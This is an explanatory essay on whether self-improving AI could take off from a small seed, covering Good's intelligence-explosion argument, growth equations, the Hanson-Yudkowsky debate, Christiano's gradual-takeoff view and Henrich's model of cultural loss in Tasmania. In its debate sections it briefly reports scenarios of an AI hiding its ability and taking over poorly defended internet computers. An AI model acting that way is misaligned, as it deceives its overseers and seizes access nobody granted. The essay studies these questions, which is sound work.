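# Could self-improving AI take off from a simple seed? The argument, the evidence and the analogy with farming and civilisation

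## The question and the terms it needs

The seed hypothesis is the idea that a small artificial system able to improve itself could grow, mostly by its own work, into something far more capable than people. For example, a few programmers might write a program that can find improvements to its own code and leave it running on a computer. Each version would be slightly better at finding improvements than the last. The improvements might run out within a week, or they might continue until the program designs AI better than its makers do. Nobody has seen this whole process happen, so people who argue about it cite precedents, including the rise of human culture among foragers, the first farming communities, the Industrial Revolution, and a few programs that have improved themselves to some degree. Supporters and critics draw opposite lessons from much the same history, partly because they mean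 different things by the hypothesis.

The loop in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements is usually called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity (better steel makes better machine tools, which make better steel). Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The seed hypothesis requires the loop to produce most of the system's improvement, though it doesn't require full automation from the first day.

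### Turing's child and Good's machine

The idea of starting with a simple program goes back to a practical difficulty in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty programmers would need fifty years, if they discarded nothing. He proposed to save work by programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

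Turing's proposal would save work only on programming, because he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also expected the first child machine to be a poor one, so an experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it. In this scheme the child machine learns, but people do all the redesigning.

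Turing came closer to the later idea with an analogy from nuclear physics. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are like the small pile and produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same but left the question open, and he described his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief".

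The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, handed the redesigning to the machine. The argument takes up two sentences of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Laid out as premises, with one unstated step filled in, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
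2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better machine than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so can its successors, because each improvement makes the next one no harder.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

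Good left out step 4, though he put the word "unquestionably" in front of his conclusion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "proportionality thesis" to a closely related claim, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and gave a simple example of how it could fail. In the example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

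Chalmers thought the thesis would probably hold for the hundred or so sizeable steps that might produce a system as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His evidence was that small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing, for example, helped to bring about the computer, which an average person would not have done. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. In research generally, good ideas tend to get harder to find. Thorstad cites drug development, where each billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

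The reply seriously weakens Chalmers's example but weakens the thesis less. Drug research got harder for human researchers whose abilities stayed roughly the same, whereas in Good's argument the researchers improve along with the product. The outcome depends on whether the designers' ability or the difficulty of the next design rises faster, and step 4 simply assumes an answer.

### Three claims that travel together

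Good's argument differs from the seed hypothesis because his machine is not small. He expected its price to be "exceedingly high", and estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. Eliezer Yudkowsky's later idea of seed AI combines Turing's modest beginning with Good's loop. A seed AI starts well below its intended abilities and improves its own design. This combined idea involves at least three claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

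One claim is that the starting system can be simple. Chalmers allowed that it could be far below human level, provided that it could already improve itself or design something better. But he added that humanity is the clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent can. "Simple" is also ambiguous. A short program may still need a vast amount of data or machinery, much as Turing's child had little mechanism but needed years of teaching.

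Another claim is that the growth is fast. Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and estimates of its length vary enormously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years.

The remaining claim is that the growth is local, meaning that one project outgrows the rest of the world combined. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea, described the typical scenario (quoted in Luke Muehlhauser, 2016). One AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". They find a big innovation in software architecture, which quickly leads to several more, and soon the system is better than everyone else put together at key tasks of "theft or innovation".

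The three claims need not be true together. Life on Earth had a simple start but took billions of years to produce a species that builds computers. AI progress could speed up enormously while dozens of companies copy one another's improvements, so that none gets far ahead. A local takeoff might begin in a government laboratory with a large share of the world's computers, which would not be a small start. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other two. For instance, a record of accelerating world economic growth is evidence about speed, but almost none about whether a single group could capture the gains.

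### The growth equation

The disagreement over step 4 fits into one line of mathematics:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the system's ability, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, c is a constant that sets the pace, and k measures how strongly the rate depends on present ability. If k is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast. If k is 2, it improves four times as fast. If k is 0, ability doesn't affect the rate and growth is linear.

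The easiest way to see what k does is through the doubling time, the time that a growing quantity takes to double. To double from level I, a system has to add a further I, and it adds at a rate proportional to I^k, so the time it needs is proportional to I^(1−k). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes 8 years:

| k | Successive doubling times, in years | Time to grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings) |
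|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 11.3, 16, 22.6 … | about 599 years |
| 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 … | 80 years |
| 2 | 8, 4, 2, 1 … | 16 years, less about six days |

If k is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If k equals 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If k is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. For k = 2 that date is year 16, because the first doubling takes 8 years, then the next ones take 4, 2, 1 and so on, which adds up to 16.

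All three curves have doubled by year 8, so an observer who knew only that could not tell them apart. At year 12 they stand at about 2.6, 2.8 and 4 times the starting level. The first two would still be hard to distinguish with any realistic measure of ability, although one takes more than seven times as long as the other to grow a thousandfold.

The value of k depends on how design effort and the difficulty of improvement change as ability rises. Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement as the design effort going into a system divided by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to ability and recalcitrance stays constant, k is 1. Step 4, read at face value as "no harder", therefore gives only exponential growth, which can be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. *Don't Fear the Reaper*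 (2017) calculates that if recalcitrance also rises with ability, growth settles towards a straight line and there is no explosion. For growth to be hyperbolic, improvement has to become easier as ability rises, or effort has to grow faster than ability.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 how that might come about. Ord (2026) describes his model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Computers double in speed every two years until AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of speeding them up. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but it makes the researchers twice as fast too, so the next takes one year, the one after takes half a year, and so on. Speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This is the k = 2 row of the table on a shorter timescale.

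Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola can still describe a process well over a large range, as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. His more serious objection concerns what he calls generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real system has to design, build and test a successor before the successor can contribute. If each trip takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, so no vertical asymptote is possible, however large the gains. Growth may still be faster than any exponential. For example, monthly growth rates that rise steadily from 10% to 20% to 30% would be alarming, even though such a rise never leads to infinity.

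The shape of growth also depends on what I measures, so a claim that AI is growing exponentially or hyperbolically means little without a stated scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating system. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

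### Five questions for any precedent

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side in the debate state its assumptions about returns on reinvested thinking formally enough for historical observations to count against them. Few of the historical cases have good enough data to determine k, but we can still compare them roughly with the seed hypothesis on five points.

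1. How small was the start? A beginning can be small in people, in lines of code, in ability or in the resources at its disposal, and a case that is small in one of these may be large in another.

2. What outside resources did the growth use? The critic Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. If people supply the tests, the data and a growing stock of computers, a rising curve may owe as much to them as to the program. The same caution applies to the equation, because a quantity whose outside inputs are also growing can look as though k were above 1 when its own feedback is weak. (Economists put the condition for acceleration without such help in terms of an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input.)

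3. How fast did it go, and did the doubling time shrink? One burst of improvement settles little. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

4. Did the first mover keep the lead? This is the test of locality. Where neighbours could copy, trade or steal the improvements, the growth may have been spectacular without leaving the originator on top.

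5. What ended the growth? Ord lists ceilings at very different heights, from the limits of intelligence itself down to the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, of the available training data, and of the particular system that began the process. A loop that stops at the last of these might never pass its makers, even if its early doublings came faster and faster.

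## The seed AI argument and the 2008 debate over it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, coined the term "seed AI". Yudkowsky (1999) defined it in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. Such an AI would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware, or until it could invent nanotechnology and so build better hardware quickly.

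Robin Hanson had already disputed the idea with Yudkowsky by email in 1998. In 2008 they debated it at length on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and those posts fill most of their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) Most later arguments about takeoff start from a position that one of them took in that debate.

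### What the seed has to contain

Yudkowsky's seed AI would be complicated, although the word "seed" suggests something tiny. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which appeared in a book in 2007, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that human intelligence is a "supersystem" of many specialised, interdependent parts. He thought an AI would need roughly the same order of complexity, on five levels. The lowest is code, which corresponds to neurons. Above it are sensory modalities, which find structure in raw input, then concepts, then thoughts built out of concepts, and finally deliberation, which is a sequence of thoughts directed at a goal. The programmers would have to get a weak version of the whole system running before it could do much for itself.

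Yudkowsky did not expect a short program to become intelligent just by being left to run. He thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for a single principle of intelligence, a habit he called "physics envy", and he warned that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He accepted that such bootstrapping was possible in theory, since evolution had done it.

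Yudkowsky thought that an AI might become good at programming well before it was good at everything else. People evolved to see objects and faces, but have no comparable sense for code. He compared the human programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. If designers gave an AI such a sense, it could perceive the structure of a program directly, and might beat human programmers while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

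Even then, people would do most of the early work. Yudkowsky described four stages in the division of labour:

1. The AI is no more use to its programmers than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do.
2. It can improve a handful of its own parts, but this hardly speeds the project up.
3. It takes over a significant share of the work, while overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
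4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.

Parity comes next, and the AI drives its own development only after that. On this account, a seed AI relies heavily on outside help for most of its early development.

### Why rewriting the improver might be different

People have always used tools to make better tools, so it isn't obvious why a self-improving AI would grow faster than an economy. To explain this, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, something of constant ability builds on a growing stock. In his main example, human culture, knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so the stock grows exponentially, but the brains doing the work have hardly changed in 50,000 years. In strong self-improvement, additions to the stock also improve whatever is doing the work.

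If brains of constant ability add to a stock of knowledge K, the growth equation is dK/dt = cK, and K grows exponentially. If the knowledge is also used to improve the brains, so that c rises in proportion to K, the equation becomes dK/dt = aK², where a is a new constant, and K grows hyperbolically.

The weak point is the starting equation. Human brains may have stayed the same, but their number rose enormously, and more people find more ideas. A fixed number of people might have added knowledge at a rate proportional only to the square root of K. Then, even if c also rose with the square root of K, growth would only be exponential.

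In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote down an equation in which the rate of progress depends on present ability, but said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. He expected sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks. In the 2002 paper he compared the process to climbing a ladder. The AI keeps climbing as long as each rung brings enough new improvements into view to reach the next; otherwise it stops until a programmer helps.

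In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky names four ways that jumps in capability can happen. A cascade occurs when one development opens the way to another, as language and intelligence did for each other among early humans. A cycle is a process whose output becomes its input on the next round, like a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Recursion occurs when an AI is given the problem of designing its own thinking.

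Cycles are much more common than recursion. Money in a savings account earns interest, which earns more interest, but the interest never raises the interest rate. Similarly, a programmer can run an optimising compiler on its own code and get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing.

The conclusion most important to Yudkowsky was that if any reasonable curve fitting the history of evolution and human invention has its output fed back into the process that produces it, the result is either flat or explosive, depending on whether it clears a threshold. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require a fine balance between the two, and he saw no reason to expect one.

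### The first replicator

Yudkowsky would compare the arrival of a self-improving AI only with the origin of life. Before life began, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star burn longer. Then, in a tidal pool or somewhere like it, a molecule (or a ring of chemicals that helped to produce one another) began to copy itself.

He supposed that the chance of such a molecule forming was 1 in 10^30, and that it made ten billion copies. Anyone sampling tidal pools at random would then be ten billion times as likely to find the pattern. But he thought it mattered far more that some of the copies contained errors. A few of the errors made better copiers, which produced errors of their own, so for the first time new patterns were being tried close to ones that had already worked. The quantity of material hardly mattered, since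 any mountain on the early Earth outweighed all the replicators together. Replacing several tons of them with a few dozen modern cells would have removed nearly all of life's mass but advanced its evolution by billions of years.

The first replicator started about as small as anything could, and no first mover has ever kept its lead so completely, since every living thing descends from it. Hanson said he disagreed with nothing important in the story. Still, it is a poor precedent for a fast takeoff, because what followed took billions of years, and a poor one for a local takeoff, because the first replicator had no competitors. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the question of sharing or trading improvements could not arise, because there was nobody else to share or trade with. An AI project, by contrast, starts among billions of people, some of whom are working on the same problem and reading the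 same papers.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on a burst of mutual improvement, using each new version to build the next. It will keep the main results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools help to improve other tools all the time, but he noted that especially favourable bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

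The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart foresaw where computing was going years before almost anyone else, and his skilled team used its own tools to make better ones. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

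Yudkowsky found it flabbergasting that anyone would compare a mouse with a self-improving AI. He blamed Engelbart's failure on a lack of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes it quicker to edit a program, but it does very little to help the programmer think of the next invention. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than a human team with good tools. We can't settle the disagreement from Engelbart's case, because it is a single attempt by a team that never aimed to dominate anything, and the people improving the tools did not become any cleverer themselves.

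### Leaks, trade and the farming comparison

Hanson treated local takeoff as a question of variance, meaning how far ahead of its rivals the best competitor finishes. He listed more than a dozen factors that affect this gap. It widens if past wins make further wins more likely, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if firms buy inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. It also narrows if information leaks, because rivals copy whatever works, and shared standards make copying easier.

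Hanson said that competitors' success varied much less with the innovations of farming and industry than with the origin of life, since earthly life seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival form. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought that this boded well for the future. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he later added that the gains had spread more and more equally across the transitions to humans, farming and industry, and that all three seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Farmers still displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming, but the benefits reached far more people than the first adopters.

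Yudkowsky thought farming "sets too low a standard" for an event of this kind. He also gave reasons why AI projects might leak less than farmers did. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists because they wanted much the same things he did. Teams whose AIs had different goals, and who believed the winner would take everything, would have less reason to share. And an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could defend them against other AIs, whereas it is hard to keep others from using a good idea.

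Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance at more than 10%.

### Content or architecture

The argument about leaks rested on a deeper disagreement about what makes a mind capable. If capability comes mostly from a good basic design, a small team that finds the design can leap ahead. If it comes mostly from an enormous stock of particular knowledge and skills, the team still has to collect that stock, and will probably do so more slowly than the rest of the world.

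In 1998 Hanson had suggested a test of whether most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights. If it did, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That was plainly not so. Yudkowsky answered that the central insight of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. This rather supports Hanson's point, because the years go into learning the physics and mathematics behind those sentences. Both men also drew on the work of the programmer Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, Lenat's program that modified its own rules of thumb. Hanson pointed to the lesson Lenat took from it, that most of the big gains had already been made and progress now depended on gathering many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat had then started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense,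 which Yudkowsky considered a failure.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, quotes Hanson's broader case that smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement but make the easy ones first, which cancels some of the benefit. Hanson also argued that growth is social, with the whole world economy improving together, and that easy big wins are rare. Yudkowsky accepted this for human genetic evolution over the past 50,000 years. Over longer periods, he said, evolution showed long stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson replied that such leaps changed growth rates but did not cause sudden jumps in the quantities that were growing. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. If AI follows the same pattern, the rest of the world would have some time to notice and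 respond.

### Analogies and abstractions

By this stage they were debating which methods of reasoning to use. Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems into three kinds. If we understand every part precisely, as with a moon rocket, we can calculate the outcome of something that has never happened. If a case resembles many earlier ones, as a building project does, the best forecast is that it will go as they did. But if the underlying causes are changing, past cases mislead, and we can only reason loosely about the causes and trust conclusions that have much stronger support than the alternatives. He put self-improving AI in the third group.

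His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce the doubling, so its pace must depend partly on how fast they think. If better minds running a million times as fast replaced them, it would be very odd for progress not to speed up. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much progress would speed up, since chip factories and experiments would not run a million times faster just because the engineers did.

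Hanson objected to the choice between surface analogy and deep causes. He said that all reasoning leaves out some details and should be judged by whether it leaves out the right ones. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing the hammer with a mask may therefore be superficial for the first purpose and exactly right for the second. He claimed that the economics of growth supplied the right abstractions for self-improving AI, because the capacity of such a system grows mainly through knowledge. Thousands of researchers had tested those abstractions over decades, he argued, whereas Yudkowsky had made up his own.

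Yudkowsky replied that using the one word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion. He added that Hanson's points about the hammer all came from examining the hammer, not from grouping it with other objects. He later complained that arguments by precedent turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite comparison and nobody can say which is right.

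Hanson denied believing in one true analogy and called the past transitions a "useful if weak" guide. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, yet growth rates had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more new factor, so he thought it unlikely to cause a fourth such rise unless our understanding of growth gave some reason to consider it special.

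Neither Hanson's method nor Yudkowsky's could establish how fast an AI would grow. Three events are very few to estimate a probability from, and in 2008 Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Economists had also tested his abstractions only on economies in which the ability of the individual worker's brain barely changed, while Yudkowsky was proposing a change in that ability. Yudkowsky's causal reasoning had no track record, and he admitted that he could use it to conclude that "things should speed up here" but not that a doubling time would halve.

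### How the positions changed

In his 2013 paper on returns to reinvested thinking, Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's growth depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. (A constant factor above 1 gives exponential growth, which corresponds to k = 1 in the growth equation, so the factor and k are different quantities.) Fermi's reactor had a factor of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrive late. If the reactor had reached the same factor without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

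An AI can also reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or renting more computers, or slowly, by building chip factories, which takes years. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the fast reinvestment sustains itself, and by the time its gains run out the AI is clever enough to find a way around the slow reinvestment. He compared this with two alternatives. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes so much more effort than the last that growth dies away. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, because the world contributes far more to AI research than any single AI does.

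The AI researcher Paul Christiano became the leading defender of gradual takeoff with his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view and his long exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this gradual takeoff would be fast by current standards. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double, while a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

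His main reason is that whenever people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. He applied this to the seed AI argument, saying that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. The mediocre AI would speed up research somewhat, so a better one would arrive sooner. Christiano accepts the feedback loop, and even runaway growth, but he denies that it would start in one laboratory without earlier AI having already sped up research. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

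Yudkowsky replied that regulation might keep half-capable AI out of the economy, so its effects would not appear in economic output until it was too late. He added that a deceptive AI might hide its ability. More fundamentally, he thought smooth progress on some underlying measure could still have abrupt effects, and that some inventions have no useful precursors. The Wright brothers did not enlarge an aeroplane that nearly flew, and no slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one. He also cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, while AI companies constantly select for usefulness. Christiano's answer seems strong where many companies are pursuing the same ability, but it is weaker if the ability that matters brings in little money until it is nearly complete.

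Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, dropped the assumption of a small seed altogether. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger wrote that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently clever AI would rapidly leave people far behind. They described seed AI as a top guess about how this would happen, made when nothing in AI worked well and researchers could reasonably suppose that progress would require understanding intelligence. On their view, self-improvement would be enough to bring this about, but it isn't the only way, and an AI that people had stumbled into building might become dangerous before it improved itself much.

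A commenter on the post objected that this rewrote history, since the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* supports the commenter. In it, Yudkowsky noted after the institute's founding that its timeline had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. Soares is still right that the claims are separable. But if the argument no longer depends on a small, cheap start, it no longer gives a reason to expect an obscure team in a basement to overtake everyone else.

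### What large neural networks bore out

Yudkowsky was wrong about the seed. Modern language models have a fairly uniform structure, and a single training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in it until the model predicts text well. Nobody designed separate levels for concepts, thoughts and deliberation, or gave the models a special sense for code. They learned to program from code that people had written. In 1998 Yudkowsky had counted neural networks among the few major successes in AI, but in his 2002 paper he treated hopes for a single key to intelligence as the field's central mistake. Soares and Bensinger concede that the institute's staff were slow to see how far deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might go. In January 2015, Soares gave it only a 10 to 40% chance of reaching general intelligence.

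Hanson was also wrong about the route to AI. He expected emulations of human brains to arrive before AI that people designed directly, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation, as Astral Codex Ten points out. He had also accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each half right about whether content or architecture matters more. Language models do depend on a vast stock of human knowledge, as Hanson thought an able machine would. But one general design absorbs that knowledge from raw text, whereas people had to enter it piece by piece in Lenat's project, and the same design works for translation, law and chemistry. Yudkowsky later said that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate, because DeepMind's game-playing programs overtook centuries of human skill without improving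 their own design. Those programs played board games, where a machine can generate its own practice, so they are weaker evidence about fields in which knowledge has to come from experiments or from people.

Of Hanson's predictions, the one that ideas would leak between developers has held up best so far. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was good at it has also held up so far. Models helped their makers a little by writing useful pieces of code long before any could have run a research programme. His forecast about world output remains untested because output has not yet doubled within either four years or one.

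## How human culture grew before farming

Humanity looks like a seed that grew. People once had no crops, metal or writing, and their descendants built cities and spacecraft without help from a cleverer designer. Yudkowsky and Soares use this precedent in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that a handful of humans "started out naked on the savannah" and worked their way up to a technological civilisation, although "we're not that smart". They conclude that a superintelligence could do the same without much difficulty, especially as it could start with the computers, factories and laboratories people have already built.

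That argument starts from a machine cleverer than people. Human culture is a precedent for takeoff from a simple seed only if its growth came mainly from what each human brain could do. If the growth came from thousands of brains passing knowledge to one another, the thing that grew was a population, which a single self-improving program does not closely resemble.

### A brain four times the size

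In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to infer the returns to intelligence from the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. That difference is modest compared with the gap in what the two species have done. He thinks better algorithms account for most of the gap, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, and humans would probably have appeared much sooner if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough. He concludes that large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware.

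He also argues that the returns did not fall off sharply along the way. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation let a brain do the same work with fewer neurons, natural selection could have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Over millions of years brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from this about the size of the returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that selection for size alone had stopped by then.

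A larger difficulty, which Yudkowsky himself raised, is that reaching the Moon took the work of many people. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and language lets humans build up knowledge over centuries. If most of our advantage comes from having acquired this ability, the gain may happen only once, and we could not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than us to repeat it.

He considers three replies. The first is that individual ability matters too, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The second is that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, so those had not exhausted the benefits of sharing knowledge. The third is that it would be surprising if so young a species had already crossed every important threshold. The first reply seems right. But the printing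 press improved communication between people without changing their minds' abilities, so it is better evidence for the benefits of connecting many thinkers than for the benefits of improving one.

### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned the collective explanation into a mathematical model. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, considered N people who learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, from the generation before them. The model works as follows:

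1. Every learner finds the most skilled person and tries to copy that person.
2. Copying is imperfect, so the typical learner ends up worse than the person copied, by an amount α.
3. Learners also differ from one another because of luck, mistakes and experiments. β measures how widely they spread, and a few of them end up better than the person they copied.
4. The next generation copies the best of these learners, and the process repeats.

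The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where z is the average skill and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is the loss from copying. The second is the benefit of being able to choose the best person to copy, and it rises with N because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. Skill improves only if N is above a critical size, N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

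Suppose that β is 1, and compare an easier skill with a harder one when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000:

| Skill | Critical size N* | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (α = 6) | about 230 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Harder (α = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

The smaller group still improves at the easier skill but gradually loses the harder one, although nobody in it has become less intelligent. Gifted people may reinvent the lost skill, but it disappears again because too few others can copy it well.

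The model doesn't produce an explosion by itself. If N stays constant, skill rises by the same amount in every generation, which is the k = 0 case of the growth equation. A larger N speeds this up, but only logarithmically. With 4 million learners instead of 4,000, the harder skill would improve about nine times as fast. Growth could accelerate if better skills fed more people, who then improved the skills further. Henrich noted that skill and population affect each other, but he left that feedback for later work.

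### Tasmania

People walked into Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land they had crossed, and the Tasmanians then lived in isolation until European explorers arrived. By then their toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

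Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost some of their technology. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones then vanish from the record. Meanwhile, the stone tools became slightly finer, as the model would predict for an easier skill. To estimate N, Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, left out children and older people, and assumed that men and women learned different crafts. This gave him an N of 800 to 1,000.

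The cold, windy climate may also have made some tools not worth having. Henrich therefore compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator and has a similar climate. Its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they used bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

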